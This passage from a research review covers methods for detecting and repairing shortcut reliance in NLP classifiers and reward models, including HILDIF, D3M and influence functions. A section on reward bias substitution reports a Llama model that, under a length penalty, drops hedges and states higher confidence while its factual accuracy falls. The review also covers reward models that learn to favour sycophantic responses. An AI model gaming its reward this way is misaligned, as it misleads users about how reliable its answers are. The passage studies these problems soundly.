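Han and Tsvetkov's repair, influence tuning, changes the training objective but not the data. It adds the training steps described earlier, which reduce the confound influence difference. They tested it on the sentence-length task and on a grammatical task called MSGS, where the label depends on whether the main verb ends in *-ing*. In the training data, the order of *the* and *a* matched the label 99.7% of the time. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over five seeds.

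| Training | Sentence length | MSGS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial training | 78.4% | 83.4% |
| Influence tuning | 80.5% | 88.2% |
| Embedding tuning | 82.2% | 87.5% |
| Artifact removed from the data | 85.0% | |

Adversarial training trains the network not to encode the artifact. Influence tuning did better than adversarial training on both tasks, and on the sentence-length task it closed half the gap to the model trained without the artifact.

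Embedding tuning worked about as well, which makes it doubtful that this success depends on influence. It uses only the gradient for the correct label's weights in the last layer. For two examples with the same label, the score reduces to the cosine between their final activations, which measures resemblance rather than a training effect. A simpler explanation is that both methods push the network to represent examples alike whether or not they share the artifact.

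The artifacts in both tasks were already known, so the repair was not needed to discover them. When an artifact is only suspected, an investigator could run the same procedure on a placebo feature. If accuracy on new kinds of data improved just as much, the extra training steps would explain the improvement better than the removal of a shortcut.

### Fine-tuning on influential examples

*FastIF* (2020) describes a way to correct a trained MultiNLI model's reliance on word overlap by fine-tuning it a little more on certain influential examples. This raised the model's accuracy on HANS by 2.5%. A similar procedure using examples the model had never trained on raised it by 2.8%. Those unseen examples could not have taught the model its shortcut, so the 2.5% gain can't show that the influential training examples taught it.

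Zylberajch, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) add a person to this procedure in their method, HILDIF. They picked five MultiNLI validation pairs that had high overlap or a hypothesis copied from one stretch of the premise. For each, they found 10 or 20 helpful training pairs, and one expert rated from 1 to 5 how similar each training pair's artifacts were to those of the validation pair. They then made ten new versions of each training pair per rating point, by replacing words with synonyms or translating the text into another language and back, and fine-tuned BERT on them.

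The table gives accuracy on HANS with 20 influential pairs, averaged over three seeds. In each cell, the first figure is for entailments and the second for non-entailments. The last two columns cover hypotheses that are an unbroken stretch of the premise and those that are a complete grammatical part of it.

| Method | Word overlap | Unbroken stretch | Grammatical part |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT before repair | 99.6 / 1.0 | 100.0 / 1.3 | 99.0 / 5.7 |
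| Influential pairs only, random validation pairs | 99.1 / 1.1 | 99.0 / 1.3 | 97.2 / 6.0 |
| New versions, picked validation pairs, no ratings | 99.3 / 3.8 | 99.2 / 4.0 | 95.0 / 32.3 |
| HILDIF, random validation pairs | 98.1 / 2.1 | 98.5 / 4.2 | 97.2 / 19.2 |
| HILDIF, picked validation pairs | 92.7 / 20.8 | 99.2 / 18.8 | 90.8 / 41.6 |

Overall accuracy rose from about 51% to 61% with the full method, while accuracy on MultiNLI stayed close to its original level. The procedure from *FastIF*, shown in the second row, made almost no difference here. The ratings helped only when used with picked validation pairs. That improvement can't have come from more data, because the runs without ratings gave every pair the maximum of 5.

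In HILDIF, the person supplied much of the diagnosis by picking pairs with the suspected artifact and then rating training pairs for the same artifact, so it is unclear what the influence scores contributed. A fair comparison would be to fine-tune BERT on the same number of new versions of high-overlap pairs, found by counting shared words instead of using influence scores. HILDIF also leaves all of MultiNLI in the training history, so a success shows that new examples can weaken the rule but doesn't identify which old examples created it.

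### Deleting the examples that hurt a group

Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, retrain without the examples they hold responsible. They group validation examples by label and artifact. For a classifier that predicts age, with gender as the artifact, the groups include old women and young men. They aim to improve worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group the model handles worst.

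They use TRAK to score each training example i for each validation example and average the scores within each group g to get τ(g)ᵢ. The averages are then combined, with more weight on groups where the model's loss ℓ is high:

$$A_i=\frac{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}\,\tau(g)_i}{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}}.$$

A negative Aᵢ means that the example seems to hurt the groups on which the model already performs poorly. D3M deletes all such examples and retrains the model. A variant, Auto-D3M, needs no group labels because it forms groups from the main direction of variation in the TRAK scores, much as ModelDiff does. The table compares the two methods with ordinary training and with deleting examples until all groups are the same size.

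| Worst-group accuracy | Age | Blond hair | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 56.7% | 45.9% | 57.9% | 67.2% |
| Equal groups | 68.5% | 88.3% | 85.5% | 67.8% |
| D3M | 75.6% | 90.0% | 87.2% | 76.0% |
| Auto-D3M | 76.0% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 75.0% |

On the age task, equalising the groups required deleting 30,000 of 50,000 images, whereas D3M needed to delete only about 10,000. D3M also did better than deleting the same number at random. This is good evidence that the deleted examples, together, had been hurting performance on the worst-performing group.

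It is less clear that these images hurt accuracy by teaching the classifier to use gender. Jain and colleagues inspected the most harmful kinds of image and found that many had wrong labels, such as platinum blond hair marked as grey. Deleting all images of five kinds, including "young" people with grey hair and "old" people with sideburns, raised worst-group accuracy to 68.4%. Sideburns are associated with being male, so some of these deletions weaken the link between age and gender. But removing wrong labels could help old women and young men even if the classifier had never used gender. Two tests could separate these explanations: deleting only the mislabelled images, and comparing how the classifier responds to changes in apparent gender in test images before and after retraining.

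Auto-D3M can also suggest artifacts that nobody has listed. On ImageNet, it separated images of tench (a kind of fish) with people from those without, and images of cooked cauliflower from raw. Deleting training examples then improved accuracy on the weaker group in each pair. The process isn't always automatic, though. For MultiNLI, Jain and colleagues inspected the directions and chose the one that captured negation.

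### Biased labels in reward models

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they train a reward model, which learns from labelers' choices between two responses to predict which one people prefer. If the labelers tend to choose longer responses, the reward model may learn to reward length.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, planted such biases in 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset. They flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer response or, in a separate dataset, 4.17% to favour the more sycophantic one (the one that flatters or agrees with the user). They trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B and ranked the comparisons by how much each raised the loss on a validation set for that bias. The length set had 2,629 comparisons in which the preferred response was helpful and short, and the sycophancy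 set had 171 in which it was helpful and objective.

The measure was the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen flipped comparison ranks above a randomly chosen unflipped one.

| Method | Length | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Reward model's confidence | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.582 | 0.533 |

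At the same rate of false alarms, influence functions also found 5.3% more of the length-biased labels than GPT-4o did, and 14.8% more of the sycophantic ones. Fifty validation comparisons were enough for good results, but they had to resemble the training data. With a validation set from another dataset, the area under the curve was only 0.620. In the original data, without planted flips, people judged 47 of the 100 highest-ranked labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random ones.

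All this concerns the labels and doesn't show that the reward model relies on length. A comparison that the longer response won can raise the loss on a set of comparisons that the shorter response won, even if the model gives length no weight, just as an example with the artifact can have a large influence in the eight-example regression. To test whether the model relies on length, one would pad a response without adding content and see whether its reward rises.

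Min and colleagues also flipped the highest-ranked labels and retrained. The table shows accuracy on the validation set of short winners and on a matching set of long winners.

| Training labels | Short winners | Long winners |
|---|---|---|
| With planted bias | 49.9% | 44.9% |
| Top 3.28% flipped | 54.5% | 42.8% |
| Top 6.56% flipped | 59.4% | 40.8% |
| Top 9.84% flipped | 64.1% | 38.1% |
| Original labels, no planted bias | 58.5% | 41.8% |

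The first and last rows are the best evidence about cause, because the two datasets differ only in the planted flips. The flips made the model worse at recognising good short answers and slightly better at recognising good long ones, as a growing preference for length would.

The repair is harder to judge because Min and colleagues chose the flips to lower the loss on the set of short winners and then measured accuracy on that same set. Some improvement was likely even if the flips corrected no real bias. With 9.84% flipped, the model did better on short winners than the one trained on the original labels. Min and colleagues suggest that the extra flips removed biases already present in the data. But accuracy on long winners fell at every step, so the model may also have learned to favor short responses regardless of quality. A control that flipped random labels among comparisons with long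 winners would show how much the influence scores contributed to the improvement.

### When reliance moves to another feature

A repair can remove one shortcut and strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to produce responses that a reward model rated highly, and subtracted a penalty for length:

$$\tilde R=R_{\text{RM}}-\lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}.$$

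The experiment used four seeds for each penalty strength λ (0, 4 and 8). As the penalty increased, average response length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on the open-ended factual questions in TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice exam did not change. Training without the penalty left both confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

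Lamparth and colleagues explain this as a shift of pressure from length to confidence. Reward models tend to score confident answers higher, and hedges take up words, so dropping hedges tends to raise the score while reducing the length penalty. However, the rise in confidence is small, and shorter responses may also have lowered accuracy directly by leaving less room to work out an answer. The experiment changed the reward rather than the reward model's training data, so it is only an analogy for deleting or relabelling examples.

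The analogy is still a reason to measure more than the targeted artifact after a repair. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repairs for such biases and found none with enough reported evidence to show that the repair had removed a bias without shifting reliance to something else. They prove that scores on a fixed set of comparisons can't show whether a repair succeeded or only shifted reliance, so they recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the responses of a model trained on the repaired reward.

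For BERT, the equivalent is to retrain without the overlap pattern and then repeat the input edits for overlap, negation, hypothesis length and word order. The negation edits are especially important if the new training data include more pairs like MultiNLI's own exceptions to the overlap rule, because about half of those exceptions also fit a crude rule about negation.
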